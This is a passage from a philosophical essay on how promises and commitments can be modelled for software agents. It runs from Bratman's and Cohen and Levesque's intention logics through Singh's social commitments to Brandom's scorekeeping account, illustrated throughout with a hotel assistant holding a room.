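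Bratman gives a practical reason for the last point. People have limited time to think, and they can't coordinate with others, or with their future selves, if every plan is always up for review. But plans that could never be changed would be just as bad. The computer scientists who took up his theory wanted programs that struck a balance between these extremes. Creel reports that one result was the Procedural Reasoning System, which was built on beliefs, desires and intentions and was first used to detect faults on NASA's Space Shuttle.

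Intentions in Bratman's sense come with norms. A clerk who intends to hold the room for a guest and also intends to let it to someone else at five is irrational, whatever he later does. But if he privately plans to hold the room and then changes his mind, he has wronged nobody, because the guest never knew of the plan and had no reason to rely on it.

### A goal that persists

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalised part of Bratman's theory in 1990. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to specify when an agent may drop its goals, which for them is to specify how the agent is committed to them. Their central definition is the persistent goal. Creel restates it, for an agent x and a proposition p, as the conjunction of three conditions:

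- GOAL(x, LATER p)
- BEL(x, ¬p)
- BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and □ means "from now on". LATER p means that p is false now and will be true at some point. BEFORE(q, r) means that if r ever comes true, q comes true first. In words, the agent wants p to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't stop wanting it until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

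For the hotel, let p be "Room 12 has stayed free for the first guest until six". At noon this is false, because it isn't six yet. If the assistant has p as a persistent goal, it can drop the goal at six, when it believes it has succeeded, or earlier if it comes to believe that success is impossible. Cohen and Levesque call this degree of commitment fanatical. They also describe a weaker kind that depends on a reason. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) adds this reason to the definition as a condition, q. If q is "the guest still wants the room", the assistant may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that she no longer wants the room.

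An intention to act is a special kind of persistent goal. The agent must be committed to having done the action while believing it was about to do it, so a room that stays empty by accident doesn't count. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who became the main critic of this approach, found odd consequences in the logic, which Creel goes through. For example, an assistant that has just sent a confirmation can't intend to send the same one again, because it already believes it has sent it.

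Singh also objects to a theorem that rests on Cohen and Levesque's assumption that no agent keeps a goal for ever. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal that p, is never wrong when it believes p, and never comes to believe that p is impossible. It must eventually drop the goal, but it can do so only after believing p, and since that belief will be true, p must come about. Singh lets p be that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is standing on top of Mount Everest. The theorem implies that Kohl will get there even if neither he nor the agent tries. Creel repairs the theory by replacing the assumption with more limited ones and by tying intentions to the results that agents expect from their actions.

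Even with these repairs, the logic has a deeper problem as an account of promises. The third condition describes what the agent will do. If the assistant drops its goal at five for no reason, the condition is false, and it follows that the assistant *never had* the persistent goal. A commitment of this kind therefore cannot be broken. Kripke made the same complaint about dispositional accounts of meaning, that they leave no room for error. Creel also points out that an agent need not be aware of the third condition and so may misjudge its own commitments.

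### Three agents and a better offer

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, took intention as basic instead of defining it from goals and beliefs. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They represent the future as a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. Something is *inevitable* if it holds on every path through the tree and *optional* if it holds on at least one. Agents then differ in how long they keep an intention. In each case the agent intends that p will inevitably come true, and it keeps this intention until:

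- BEL(p), if it is blindly committed
- BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p), if it is single-minded
- BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p), if it is open-minded

Here ◇ means "eventually". A blind agent persists until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes that success is possible, and an open-minded agent gives up if success is no longer among its goals.

Suppose that at five o'clock a second guest offers the assistant twice the price for Room 12. A blindly committed assistant refuses. A single-minded one also refuses, because the offer doesn't make it impossible to keep the room until six. An open-minded assistant's response depends on its goals. If it still has the goal of keeping the room for the first guest, it refuses. If it only wanted revenue, and holding the room was the best way to get it at noon, the offer may remove the goal of keeping the room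 for the first guest, in which case the assistant sells to the second.

Now suppose there was no offer, but a pipe burst at half past four and flooded the room. The single-minded and open-minded assistants both give up, because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent only goals that it believes it can achieve. The blind assistant can't believe that the flood has ruined its plan, because their axioms require an agent to believe that whatever it intends is possible. The axioms also require every agent to drop each intention eventually, and a blind agent can do that only by believing it has succeeded, so the assistant will eventually believe that it held the room, whether or not it did.

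Finally, suppose the first guest writes at four to say that she no longer needs the room. Her message would release a person who had promised to hold it. The single-minded assistant still believes that it can keep the room empty until six, so it does. It is committed to a state of affairs, not to her, so she can't release it. Levesque and colleagues' extra condition could make the goal depend on her wishes, but her wishes would then be just another fact about the world, like the state of the plumbing.

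The open-minded assistant that sells the room at five has done what its axiom requires. The first guest can say that it lacked the strategy she had hoped for, but none of the three axioms gives her grounds to say that it wronged her.

*On Acting Together* comes closer by adding a second party. Two drivers set off in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. If each intends only to do his part while the other does, A may realise that he doesn't know the way himself and speed off without telling B. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint persistent goal, under which a driver who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires a new goal of making sure they both know. An assistant with such a joint goal would write to the guest as soon as the pipe burst. Telling the other party is a large part of what we expect of people who make promises. But the joint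 goal consists entirely of what the two parties believe and want, and a guest cannot look inside the assistant to see whether it has one.

### What other agents can check

By the late 1990s some firms were running systems of programs that exchanged messages, but programs from different vendors could not communicate. Engineers hoped to change that with a shared standard for what the messages meant, and the best-known proposal came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Its standard gives each type of message preconditions for sending it and an intended effect. An agent that tells another agent something must believe it, and must choose among three types of message according to what it thinks the other already believes.

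In 1998 Singh objected that nobody could check whether an agent complied with a standard based on beliefs and intentions. A useful standard should let us find out which program was at fault when an exchange goes wrong, but with this kind we would first have to find out what the programs believed. Most programs have no component labelled "beliefs", and two that do, with identical contents, may still behave differently because the rest of their code differs. The intentional stance doesn't help, because it lets us describe a program as having beliefs but gives us no way to determine which ones are uniquely its own. In the end, a program would comply if its designer wrote in the documentation that it did. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) concludes that meanings based on beliefs and intentions are unsuitable for most systems in which independent agents of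 different designs must interact.

He objected only to using a program's private beliefs and intentions to define what its messages mean to others, not to building the program around them. Private intentions don't settle what people's messages mean to others either. For example, someone who wins an auction owes the price even if she never meant to pay.

### Debtor, creditor and condition

The alternative was to treat a commitment as a relation between agents. This changed the subject of study as well as the method. Singh recalls that in earlier work on artificial intelligence, a commitment bound a single agent to a belief or a course of action, and that planners of the 1970s were designed to make as few commitments as possible to keep their options open.

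In "Commitments: From Individual Intentions to Groups and Organizations" (1995), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished internal from social commitment. An internal commitment is roughly what Cohen and Levesque had defined. In a social commitment, one agent is committed to another to do something that the other wants done. The other gains the right to check whether he is doing it, demand that he do it, and protest if he doesn't. An insincere promise therefore creates a social commitment without an internal one. This fits the ordinary view that a clerk who says he will hold a room is committed to holding it, even if he has no intention of doing so.

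In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a commitment between agents as C(x, y, G, p), which means that x, the debtor, is committed to y, the creditor, to bring about p within a group G. The group supplies the norms that apply and settles disputes between the two. Singh requires that p be judged by the state of the world and not by anyone's opinion of it, unless p itself mentions an opinion, so a commitment to keep the sky green is different from a commitment to make it look green to the creditor.

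*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses a later notation that adds a condition. C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent) means that the debtor will bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. For example, the assistant might write, "If you send a deposit by two, I will hold Room 12 until six." The commitment is conditional until the deposit arrives, and it expires if none arrives by two. Once the guest pays, the commitment is "detached", meaning that it is now unconditional. Cancelling the commitment counts as a violation only after it is detached.

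Singh lists six operations on commitments. Except for discharge, an agent can typically perform them just by sending the right message.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | At the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Starts the commitment | Usually the debtor | The assistant sends its message at noon |
| Discharge | Satisfies it by making p true | The debtor | The room is still free at six |
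| Cancel | Revokes it | The debtor, if the group's policies allow | The hotel withdraws the hold under its terms |
| Release | Ends it without success or failure | The creditor or the group | The guest writes that she no longer needs the room |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | The new debtor or the group | A sister hotel takes over the hold |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | The guest passes the hold to her brother |

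These operations handle the cases that gave the three agents trouble. If the first guest writes at four, she releases the commitment and the hotel may let the room. If the assistant sells the room at five, the commitment stays on record and the sale violates it, unless the terms allow the hotel to cancel. Neither result depends on what the assistant believed or wanted. Likewise, the timer that releases rooms at 1.44 p.m. violates a commitment each time, even if it releases them every day.

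*Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) also separates the two halves of the hotel's message. "Room 12 is free" creates a dialectical commitment, in which an agent takes a position on a question of fact. "I will hold it until six" creates a practical commitment to bring something about.

Singh's 1999 notation leaves out time for simplicity, so "until six" has to go inside p. Chesani (2013) uses a logic of events with exact times that lets a monitor track commitments while a system runs. Such a monitor could report the violation at 1.44 without access to the assistant's code, as Singh had wanted. But Chesani concedes that wider adoption of social commitments "is yet to come", so there was little experience by then with commercial programs that worked this way.

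### Kibble on challenges and reasons

A monitor can establish that the assistant broke a commitment, but it can't ask the assistant why. In *Communication Breakdown?* (2017), Kibble argues that agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions are not fully rational because they can't take part in exchanges where one party asks another for its reasons. He starts from José Luis Bermúdez's proposal that a theory of rationality must guide action, explain and predict it, and assess it against norms. Belief-desire-intention models are designed for choosing actions. Their "beliefs" are data structures that record the state of the world, and Kibble doubts that these amount to the conceptual knowledge that philosophers such as Donald Davidson require of a believer.

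To assess actions, Kibble turns to philosophers who tie rationality to argument, chiefly Jürgen Habermas but also Robert Brandom. Brandom holds that a speaker who makes a claim commits to defending it if challenged. Kibble finds no provision for such a defence in the agents he examines. In Cohen and Levesque's theory of communication, an agent can reject a request, and the sender can then repeat it or give up. But the receiver can't raise specific objections, and the sender can't offer evidence to change the receiver's mind.

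Singh's social semantics does better in one respect, because it follows Habermas in attaching three claims to each message: that its content is true, that the sender is sincere, and that the sender is justified in sending it. But Kibble notes that it too has no message for challenging or justifying these claims. If the assistant writes "Room 12 is free", a guest who has just met someone coming out of the room cannot use the system to ask "How do you know?"

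Adding message types called "challenge" and "justify" would be easier than getting a program to use them well, and Kibble had already found difficulties with using Brandom's theory for this purpose. In *Reasoning, representation and social practice*, Kibble reads Brandom as saying that a speaker's commitments are a social status that depends on how other speakers treat her. Each speaker keeps track of what the others are committed to and must also work out what follows from their claims. Kibble cites an earlier result by Levesque for a different formal system. In that system, the time needed to compute what an agent explicitly believes grows in proportion to the number of stored sentences, while the time needed to compute everything those beliefs imply grows exponentially. Kibble admits that the result may not carry over. People manage by drawing only the consequences that matter, and a program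 could presumably do the same, but its designers would need an account of which ones matter.

### Whom the record binds

If the hotel adopts Singh's system, its database might contain C(assistant, guest, hotel bookings, Room 12 held until six), but that entry alone binds nobody. An engineer who simulates a thousand bookings will create a thousand such entries without anyone owing anyone a room. A commitment can also exist without an entry, since Singh allows for implicit commitments that no agent represents, such as the commitment not to push into a queue at a bus stop. The entry records a commitment only if there is a group whose members treat messages like the assistant's as binding. Singh includes such a group in his definition of a commitment, so his logic can show what follows from a commitment but not how the first one comes to exist.

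The logic doesn't settle who the debtor is either. It would work equally well with "hotel" in place of "assistant", because Singh counts organisations as agents. There is a good case for that substitution. Kibble cites Davidson's view that machines such as unmanned drones act as they do because the people who design and operate them have certain desires, and it is likewise the hotel that wants its guests to rely on its messages. Even if we treat the hotel as having delegated the commitment to the program, Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, keeps the original debtor ultimately responsible. (What a court would order the hotel to pay is a separate question.)

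In some settings, it would matter that the entry names the program itself. If programs traded rooms in a market that excluded any program that violated three commitments, the other traders would hold the program to its record, and it would lose something by selling at five. Designers would then have reason to build assistants that check their records before accepting an offer. Such an assistant would turn the second guest away *because* a commitment was on record, which is closer to obeying a rule than anything the blind or single-minded agent does.

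But a database lock also responds to a record, without treating it as a reason, and Singh's operations require no more than that of the assistant. They require only that somebody in the group keep accurate records and treat violations as violations, which the hotel manager and guests can do between them without the assistant.

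## Commitment as a social status: Brandom's account of 1994

Singh's logic assumes a group whose members treat certain messages as binding. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom tries to explain what people must do to form such a group. Roughly, they keep track of each member's commitments and respond when someone fails to meet one. He starts with claims such as "Room 12 is free" and discusses plans later because he thinks people can reason about what to do only if they can already make and defend claims.

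### Regulism and regularism

Regulism is Brandom's name for the view that a norm is always an explicit rule, which people follow by understanding it and acting accordingly. A hotel might have the rule "Never let a held room to anyone else." A clerk has to apply this rule to cases, and she can misapply it. She may wonder whether lending Room 12 to a colleague for a nap counts as letting it. The manager could write a second rule to explain the first, but the clerk could misapply that one too. If applying a rule correctly always required another rule, she could never start. Brandom concludes that people must be able to act correctly or incorrectly in practice before anybody states a rule. Sellars's regress concerned a child learning her first language, whereas this one also affects adults who can already state every rule.

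Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, illustrates the regress with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. A speaker cannot rule out this reading of "green" by citing another rule, just as Kripke's speaker could not rule out "quus" that way.

Regularism is the view that following a norm is just behaving regularly. Suppose that for a month the hotel's desk has released every unclaimed room at six, just as the evening shift arrived. The desk has conformed to both "release at six" and "release when the evening shift arrives". If the shift comes at seven tomorrow, the month's record doesn't determine when the desk ought to release a room. The eight-bit adder raised the same problem, and Brandom agrees with Kripke that dispositions don't solve it, because if the norm is whatever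 the desk is disposed to do, nothing it is disposed to do can be a mistake.

Brandom instead looks at how people treat one another's behaviour. Hattiangadi describes three layers in his explanation. People have normative statuses, such as being committed, because others attribute those statuses to them. Attributing a status is a practical attitude that need not be put into words. In the simplest case, having this attitude consists in being disposed to sanction a performance, that is, to treat it as correct or incorrect by rewarding or punishing it. In a community without language, the sanction might be a beating. Other sanctions only change a person's status, as when a guest who left without paying loses the right to book again.

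### What the parrot doesn't know

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and wires a sensor to a loudspeaker that plays the same words in the same circumstances. Both may respond to red things as reliably as a person does. Brandom asks what a person who reports that something is red can do that the parrot and the sensor can't.

Brandom answers that the person can use her report as a reason and can give reasons for it. She knows that if the thing is red, it is coloured and not green, and that if it is scarlet, it is red. The parrot makes the right noise at the right time but doesn't know what follows from it. Brandom calls the person's capacity sapience and distinguishes it from sentience, the kind of awareness that the parrot also has. He accepts that she also needs the parrot's ability to respond reliably to red things. Without it, she couldn't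 report them, whatever she knew about what follows from a thing being red.

Most of the inferences she relies on are good because of the content of their non-logical words, not their logical form. Brandom, in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, follows Sellars in calling these material inferences. For example, from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Philadelphia" we may infer "Philadelphia is to the east of Pittsburgh". A logician might want to add the premise "If Pittsburgh is to the west of Philadelphia, then Philadelphia is to the east of Pittsburgh". Brandom says we can add this, but doing so only puts into words an inference we already accepted.

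Material inferences usually have exceptions. If I strike a dry, well-made match, it will light. But if it is also in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't. If it is in the field but inside a Faraday cage, which keeps such fields out, it will light after all, unless someone has also pumped the oxygen out of the room. Brandom thinks nobody could specify all the exceptions in advance. Saying that the match will light "other things being equal" acknowledges that there are exceptions without specifying them.

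The same goes for "Room 12 is free, so you can sleep there tonight." The inference fails if a pipe has burst over the bed, holds again if the hotel can dry the room by evening, and fails again if the drying has blown the fuse for the lights. A speaker who understands "Room 12 is free" must be able to tell which new facts affect the inference, and it's hard to see how a fixed list of approved inferences could give her that ability.

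Brandom goes further and holds that a sentence gets its meaning from its place in such inferences. This view, inferentialism, is more controversial than the contrast with the parrot. He argues for it partly by pointing out that inferring is something people do, so an account of meaning based on inference fits naturally with an account of practice. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, replies that asserting is also something people do, and that truth is in some sense the standard for doing it correctly. A theory that explains meaning by the conditions under which sentences are true can therefore be just as closely connected with practice. If MacFarlane is right, one can accept Brandom's account of commitment and reject his theory of meaning.

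### Keeping score

In Brandom's model of conversation, each participant keeps score on all the others. MacFarlane describes a simple version in which a scorekeeper has a list for each speaker of the claims to which that speaker is committed, and puts a star beside those to which the speaker is also entitled. Speakers change the lists by making, challenging and withdrawing assertions. How the lists change depends on three relations between claims:

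- An inference *preserves commitment* if commitment to the premises counts as commitment to the conclusion. Anyone who says that Room 12 is free is also committed to the claim that nobody is staying in it, even if she hasn't thought about it.
- An inference *preserves entitlement* if entitlement to the premises counts as entitlement to the conclusion, unless something defeats it. A clerk who is entitled to say that Room 12 is free is normally entitled to say that someone can sleep there tonight, but not if he has heard about the pipe.
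- Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. "Room 12 is free" and "Somebody is staying in Room 12" are incompatible.

Scorekeepers normally treat a speaker as entitled to what she asserts until they have reason to doubt it. Without this default, she would have to support every claim before making it, including the claims she used as support. Wanderer explains in *Brandom's Challenges* that an assertion combines authority with responsibility. The speaker authorises others to repeat the claim on her word and undertakes to defend it if somebody appropriately challenges it. She can defend it by asserting something that supports it, by deferring to the person who told her, or by challenging the challenge.

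Suppose the guest and the hotel manager both keep score on the assistant as they would on a human clerk. Whether they would be right to do so is a separate question. The manager can read all the messages. The table covers only the claim that Room 12 is free.

| What happens | Guest's score for the assistant | Guest's score for herself | Manager's score for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes, "Room 12 is free" | Committed and entitled | Committed and entitled, on the assistant's word | Committed and entitled |
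| The guest writes, "Are you sure? Your website lists it as taken" | Committed, not entitled | No commitment either way | Committed, not entitled |
| The assistant writes, "The housekeeper checked this morning and told me it was free" | Committed and entitled | Committed and entitled, on the housekeeper's word | Committed and entitled |
| The guest arrives and sees a man unpacking in Room 12 | Committed and entitled | Committed and entitled to the claim that it is taken | Committed and entitled |
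| The guest writes, "Somebody is staying in Room 12" | Committed, not entitled | Committed and entitled to the claim that it is taken | Committed, not entitled |
| The assistant writes, "I take back what I said" | Not committed | Committed and entitled to the claim that it is taken | Not committed |

When the guest sees the man unpacking, she concludes that the assistant is wrong, but she may still think that the housekeeper's word gave it a good reason for what it said. The manager hasn't seen the man, so his score doesn't change until she writes. Scorekeepers treat her message as a challenge because it contains an assertion incompatible with the assistant's. The assistant could try to answer the challenge by saying that the man is a plumber unpacking his tools. If it withdraws its claim instead, it also loses any commitments it had only because they followed from that claim, such as the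 commitment that nobody is staying in the room. It can then become entitled to say that Room 12 is taken, which it couldn't do while it was committed to the opposite.

The rule for incompatible claims is less clear when both are on the same list. Suppose the assistant tells one guest that Room 12 is free and another that it is taken. On MacFarlane's reading, a scorekeeper removes the star from both claims. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, objects that Brandom can't intend this, since Brandom allows that someone with incompatible commitments may be entitled to one of them. Laurier suggests that being entitled to one claim, not merely committed to it, excludes entitlement to the other. This seems to fit the hotel case better. If the housekeeper has just met the occupant and reported it, the assistant should still be entitled to "taken", even though it told another guest the room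 was free.

### Relying on a speaker

The guest can rely on the message in two ways. She could treat it as evidence, reasoning that the assistant said Room 12 was free and is usually right about rooms, so the room is probably free. Sellars's thermometer would support the same kind of reasoning. Or she could accept the claim on the assistant's authority. Wanderer says that she may then repeat it to her sister and, if her sister doubts it, pass the job of defending it back to the assistant. She doesn't need evidence that the assistant is reliable, but she loses the right to rely on the claim if someone raises a doubt that the assistant can't answer.

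This is closer to a normative expectation than a forecast, because somebody owes her an explanation if the room is taken.

MacFarlane finds a gap in this account. Brandom's scorekeepers decide for themselves which claims support which, so a speaker can recover entitlement by saying something that she doesn't regard as a reason. In MacFarlane's example, a man says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, says that it's a red Winesap, a variety of apple. A scorekeeper who thinks red Winesaps are ripe will restore his entitlement, even if he sees no connection between the two claims. Similarly, an assistant might reply to every challenge with the contents of the reservation table, and guests who think the table is good evidence would restore the assistant's star.

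MacFarlane concludes that Brandom's rules govern scorekeeping and do not specify when someone has made an inference. They also don't specify what anyone should infer. A clerk committed to the claim that Room 12 is free is also committed to the claim that nobody is staying there. But if he then meets the occupant, he should give up the first claim rather than infer the second.

This makes the difference between a speaker and a parrot harder to state. A parrot that happened to squawk "It's scarlet" when asked for a reason would score as well as a person. Brandom can answer that everyone who takes part in his game assesses moves as well as making them, and the parrot keeps no score on anybody, including itself. If so, we can't tell from a speaker's own list whether it understands what it says. We have to know how it treats what others say and whether it notices problems with its own claims.

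### Attributing and undertaking

When the guest sees the man unpacking, she still lists "Room 12 is free" among the assistant's commitments, but not among her own. She *attributes* the commitment to the assistant but doesn't *undertake* it. Brandom uses the same distinction to explain what it is to treat someone as knowing something. Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. As Wanderer explains it, someone who treats the assistant as knowing that Room 12 is free attributes to it a commitment, which corresponds to belief, and entitlement to that commitment, which corresponds to justification. They also undertake the commitment themselves, which corresponds to truth, because calling the claim true is a way of endorsing it. After the guest has seen the man, she can still attribute a justified belief to the assistant, but she won't treat it as knowing that the room is free.

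The account is social partly because an assertion gives the speaker authority and responsibility only if other people can take up the claim and challenge it. It is also social because a status is always part of a score that somebody keeps for somebody. In Brandom's "I–Thou" account, individuals interpret each other and there is no single official scorekeeper. He contrasts this with "I–We" accounts, in which an individual is right or wrong by the standard of the community as a whole. If the community's view settled what was correct, the whole community could never be wrong, whereas on Brandom's account one guest can attribute a mistake to everyone else in the hotel.

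She and the manager could also be mistaken. If the hotel's staff forget a message and the guest forgets it too, the hotel presumably still owes her the room, even though nobody's score includes the commitment. Brandom can say that the commitment still exists only if it depends on how people *ought* to keep score, and not just on how they do. This addition causes most of the problems discussed below.

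### "I will hold it until six"

After its claim about the room, the hotel assistant's message says what the assistant is going to do. Brandom distinguishes doxastic commitments, which people acknowledge when they believe something, from practical commitments, which they acknowledge when they intend something. He uses "will" for a prediction and "shall" for a practical commitment. In his usage, an assistant that had only predicted its own behaviour would write "I will hold it", while one that had committed itself would write "I shall hold it". Ordinary English doesn't reliably mark this difference, and neither does the assistant's message.

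A person who perceives something red responds to it by acknowledging a commitment. When she acts, she brings something about in response to a commitment she has acknowledged. Brandom thinks perception and action both depend on reliable dispositions, much as Sellars thought that speakers must mostly avoid contradicting themselves. But she can acknowledge a practical commitment without having any reason for it. In Brandom's model, intentions stand to reasons as commitments stand to entitlements.

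Practical commitments can also be conclusions of material inferences. One of Brandom's examples is "I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie." Many philosophers, following David Hume, would say that this leaves out a premise about what the employee wants. They can point out that the similar inference "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella" fails if the speaker wants to get wet. Brandom accepts that it fails but denies that a desire to stay dry was a hidden premise. Similarly, the inference that a struck match will light fails in an electromagnetic field, but nobody thinks that "there is no electromagnetic field" was a hidden premise.

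The hotel's version would be "I have told a guest that I would hold Room 12, so I shall not let it to anyone else." A clerk can treat this inference as good even when he would much prefer to let the room. In Brandom's view, words like "ought" allow people to say that they endorse such patterns of inference. When the guest says the desk ought to keep her room, she endorses the inference for whoever is on duty, whatever that person wants. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent couldn't be bound like this, because its commitment lasted only as long as its goal.

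Brandom's practical commitments correspond to intentions, so to get a promise from them we have to add that somebody else controls whether the commitment ends. A speaker can usually take back a claim, and someone who intends to do something can change her mind, but the assistant can't get out of a promise by writing "I take back what I said." Singh deals with this by giving the creditor the power to release the debtor.

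### Does regularism come back with the sanctions?

Brandom rejects the idea that a norm is a regularity in people's behaviour. But if taking someone to be committed just means being disposed to punish her, he seems to have replaced regularities in behaviour with regularities in punishment. Hattiangadi argues that he then faces the same problem of too many regularities.

She imagines John and Emma, two members of a community that has no language or concepts yet. John points at something and makes the sounds "That's red." As a result, Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others, and some time later she does punish him. He may have broken a commitment to say "That's not blue" or a commitment to say "That's not grue". Emma's dispositions fit both, and she can't have had one of them in mind, because at this stage nobody can have anything in mind. Brandom says that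 a set of responses, or even of dispositions to respond, does not reinforce any one regularity. If Emma does understand which commitment she is enforcing, she must already be applying a rule, and we can ask what makes her application correct. So Brandom faces either the problem he found in regularism or the regress he found in regulism.

The same is true of the desk and the evening shift. Suppose guests complained last year every time the desk let a room go before six, and the shift always arrived at six. Their complaints fit "hold until six" and "hold until the evening shift arrives" equally well. Complaints can also be mistaken. If punishing something were enough to make it wrong, the hotel would be at fault whenever a guest misread "Room 12" as "Room 21" and complained that her room was gone.

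The philosopher Gideon Rosen raised a related objection in "Who Makes the Rules around Here?" (1997). As Hattiangadi reports it, Rosen sees no sensible way to understand the claim that something is correct because people first take it to be correct. Taking the desk's behaviour to be correct presumably means taking it to meet some standard, and then the standard seems to have to exist already. Hattiangadi grants that some things, such as money, do exist because people take them to exist. But this explanation of money relies on what people think about it, and Brandom is trying to explain how people come to have thoughts with content at all.

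Brandom replies that his account is normative throughout. He says at the start of *Making It Explicit* that he doesn't mean to replace words like "correct" and "committed" with descriptions of behaviour. People can punish someone correctly or incorrectly, and some punishments consist only of changes in what a person is committed or entitled to. So the guest's complaint about Room 21 doesn't put the hotel at fault, because she ought not to have complained. In a 1997 response to critics, he also said he was committed to the view that norms existed before language, among "proto-hominids" who treated each other's actions as incorrect by beating each other with sticks.

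Hattiangadi thinks he can't have both. If the hominids can't think, their beatings don't attribute one status rather than another, and calling the beatings correct or incorrect doesn't change this. She considers some replies he could give. Perhaps the hominids can detect norms that are already there, but Brandom holds that norms are in some sense our own creation. Perhaps we, as interpreters, attribute the norms to them, as an anthropologist might with a community whose language she is learning. But then their practice would have norms only because of our explicit talk about norms, and Brandom wanted to explain explicit talk by practice. Or perhaps he takes norms as basic. She admits that most of the book can be read this way, but then he hasn't solved the problem about rules he set out to solve. She calls the theory "at best a sophisticated dispositionalism" and thinks its defenders should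 reconsider whether dispositions can account for correctness.

Kiesselbach, in *Constructing Commitment*, argues that Brandom's account can use normative terms without being viciously circular. He says we can describe people's practical attitudes as dispositions, without normative words, and these attitudes can still help determine whether they themselves are appropriate. This would explain how a community could correct its own corrections, as when guests come to disapprove of someone who complains too readily. A defender still has to explain how attitudes that fit two norms equally well help make one of them the norm in force, because adding more attitudes of the same kind also adds more ways to interpret them.

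I think the objection damages Brandom's account of where thought comes from more than his account of promises. A guest and a clerk can already think about rooms and times, so we can explain how their treating a message as binding helps to make it binding, much as we explain money. Rosen's and Hattiangadi's arguments become so hard to answer only when the account must also supply the contents of their thoughts. But Brandom's reply also makes his theory harder to use as a test. Since he doesn't define norms in terms of behaviour, we can't determine from a record of who punished whom whether the members of an unfamiliar group hold one another to commitments or only coerce one another.

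### Is commitment a normative notion?

Brandom's basic normative notions are commitment and entitlement, which he says correspond to obligation and permission. Laurier argues that they can't, because someone who is obliged to do something is also permitted to do it. But someone can be committed to a thing without being entitled to it, like the clerk who promises a room that a colleague has already rented out. Brandom also suggests that being committed to do something could be defined as not being entitled not to do it. Laurier points out that a person with two incompatible commitments then couldn't be entitled to carry out either, although Brandom thinks she can be.

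Laurier also doubts that commitments always give people reasons to act, though it might be enough if they did. Suppose you are committed to killing your neighbour because you said you would. It doesn't follow that you have a reason to do it, at least not in the sense in which you have a reason to do something you are entitled to do. One could reply that you have a very weak reason, which the wrongness of killing outweighs. Philosophers often treat conflicting obligations this way, distinguishing provisional obligations from final ones, but Laurier thinks commitments have no such distinction.

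On Brandom's account, someone who is committed to the sky's being red is thereby committed to its not being blue. Laurier argues that the relation between these two commitments isn't normative. It isn't a matter of what she *ought* to do, because the scorekeeper has already added the second commitment to her list and she can't avoid having it. There is a normative relation between her *acknowledgements* of the commitments, because it would be irrational to accept that the sky is red and refuse to accept that it isn't blue. Laurier therefore proposes to base the account on acknowledgements, and he wonders what purpose the status of being committed would still serve.

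If the hotel's assistant has said that Room 12 is free, a guest can add "nobody is staying in Room 12" to her list of its commitments without the assistant doing anything further. On Laurier's view, the assistant would go wrong if it refused to accept this consequence when somebody pointed it out. A scorekeeper can attribute commitments to anyone, but only someone who can acknowledge some claims and refuse to acknowledge others can be irrational in this way. I don't think it follows that we can do without commitments altogether. When the guest complains about a broken promise, her complaint is about what the assistant was committed to, and she can make it even if the assistant never acknowledges anything again.

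### Challenging someone

Brandom describes a challenge by its effect on a third party's score. If a listener treats one speaker's challenge to another's claim as successful, the listener stops treating people as entitled to that claim until the second speaker defends it. Wanderer points out that this could happen even if the speakers never interact. Suppose a guest writes on a travel site that a man is living in Room 12, and the manager reads her post. He may stop treating the assistant as entitled to say that the room is free, though the guest has never written to the assistant and it hasn't seen her post.

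Wanderer argues that this leaves out part of what a challenge is. Someone who makes a claim undertakes to defend it when challenged, and if she says nothing, she has failed to defend it, just as if she had given a bad answer. But the assistant doesn't fail to defend its claim by not replying to a post on a travel site. It fails only if somebody puts the challenge to it and it recognises the challenge. It can't then ignore the challenge, because silence amounts to refusing to answer. Wanderer contrasts this with merely asking for reasons. A guest who asks out of curiosity how the assistant knows about the room implies no doubt about its claim, and Wanderer supposes that the assistant could ignore her without giving up its right to the claim.

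The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already complained that Brandom's scorekeeper is more like an audience judging a debate than like the person a speaker is talking to. Brandom accepted this as a broadly fair description but didn't think it was a problem. Wanderer thinks Brandom should add the missing relation between challenger and challenged, and can do so without changing the rest of his theory. Brandom mainly wanted to explain meaning, and comparing the scores before and after the challenge may be enough for that.

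Wanderer makes a similar suggestion about assertions. He thinks that a speaker who asserts something, even to nobody in particular, calls on anyone who comes across the assertion to respond. This would help explain why people can feel insulted when others don't believe them. A promise, by contrast, is aimed at a particular person. The manager or a passing stranger could read "I will hold it until six" and add it to the assistant's score, but only the guest can release the assistant from the promise, and she is the one who is owed an answer if the room is gone at five.

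## Could a program join the practice of giving reasons?

Brandom's description of scorekeeping doesn't mention brains or bodies, so a program that kept score properly would presumably count as a player. Philosophers argued about whether any program could do this long before programs could converse fluently. Some thought that machines lack the kind of caring that a speaker needs to be answerable for anything. Brandom asked whether an algorithm could build the ability to talk from simpler abilities.

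### Computers that don't care

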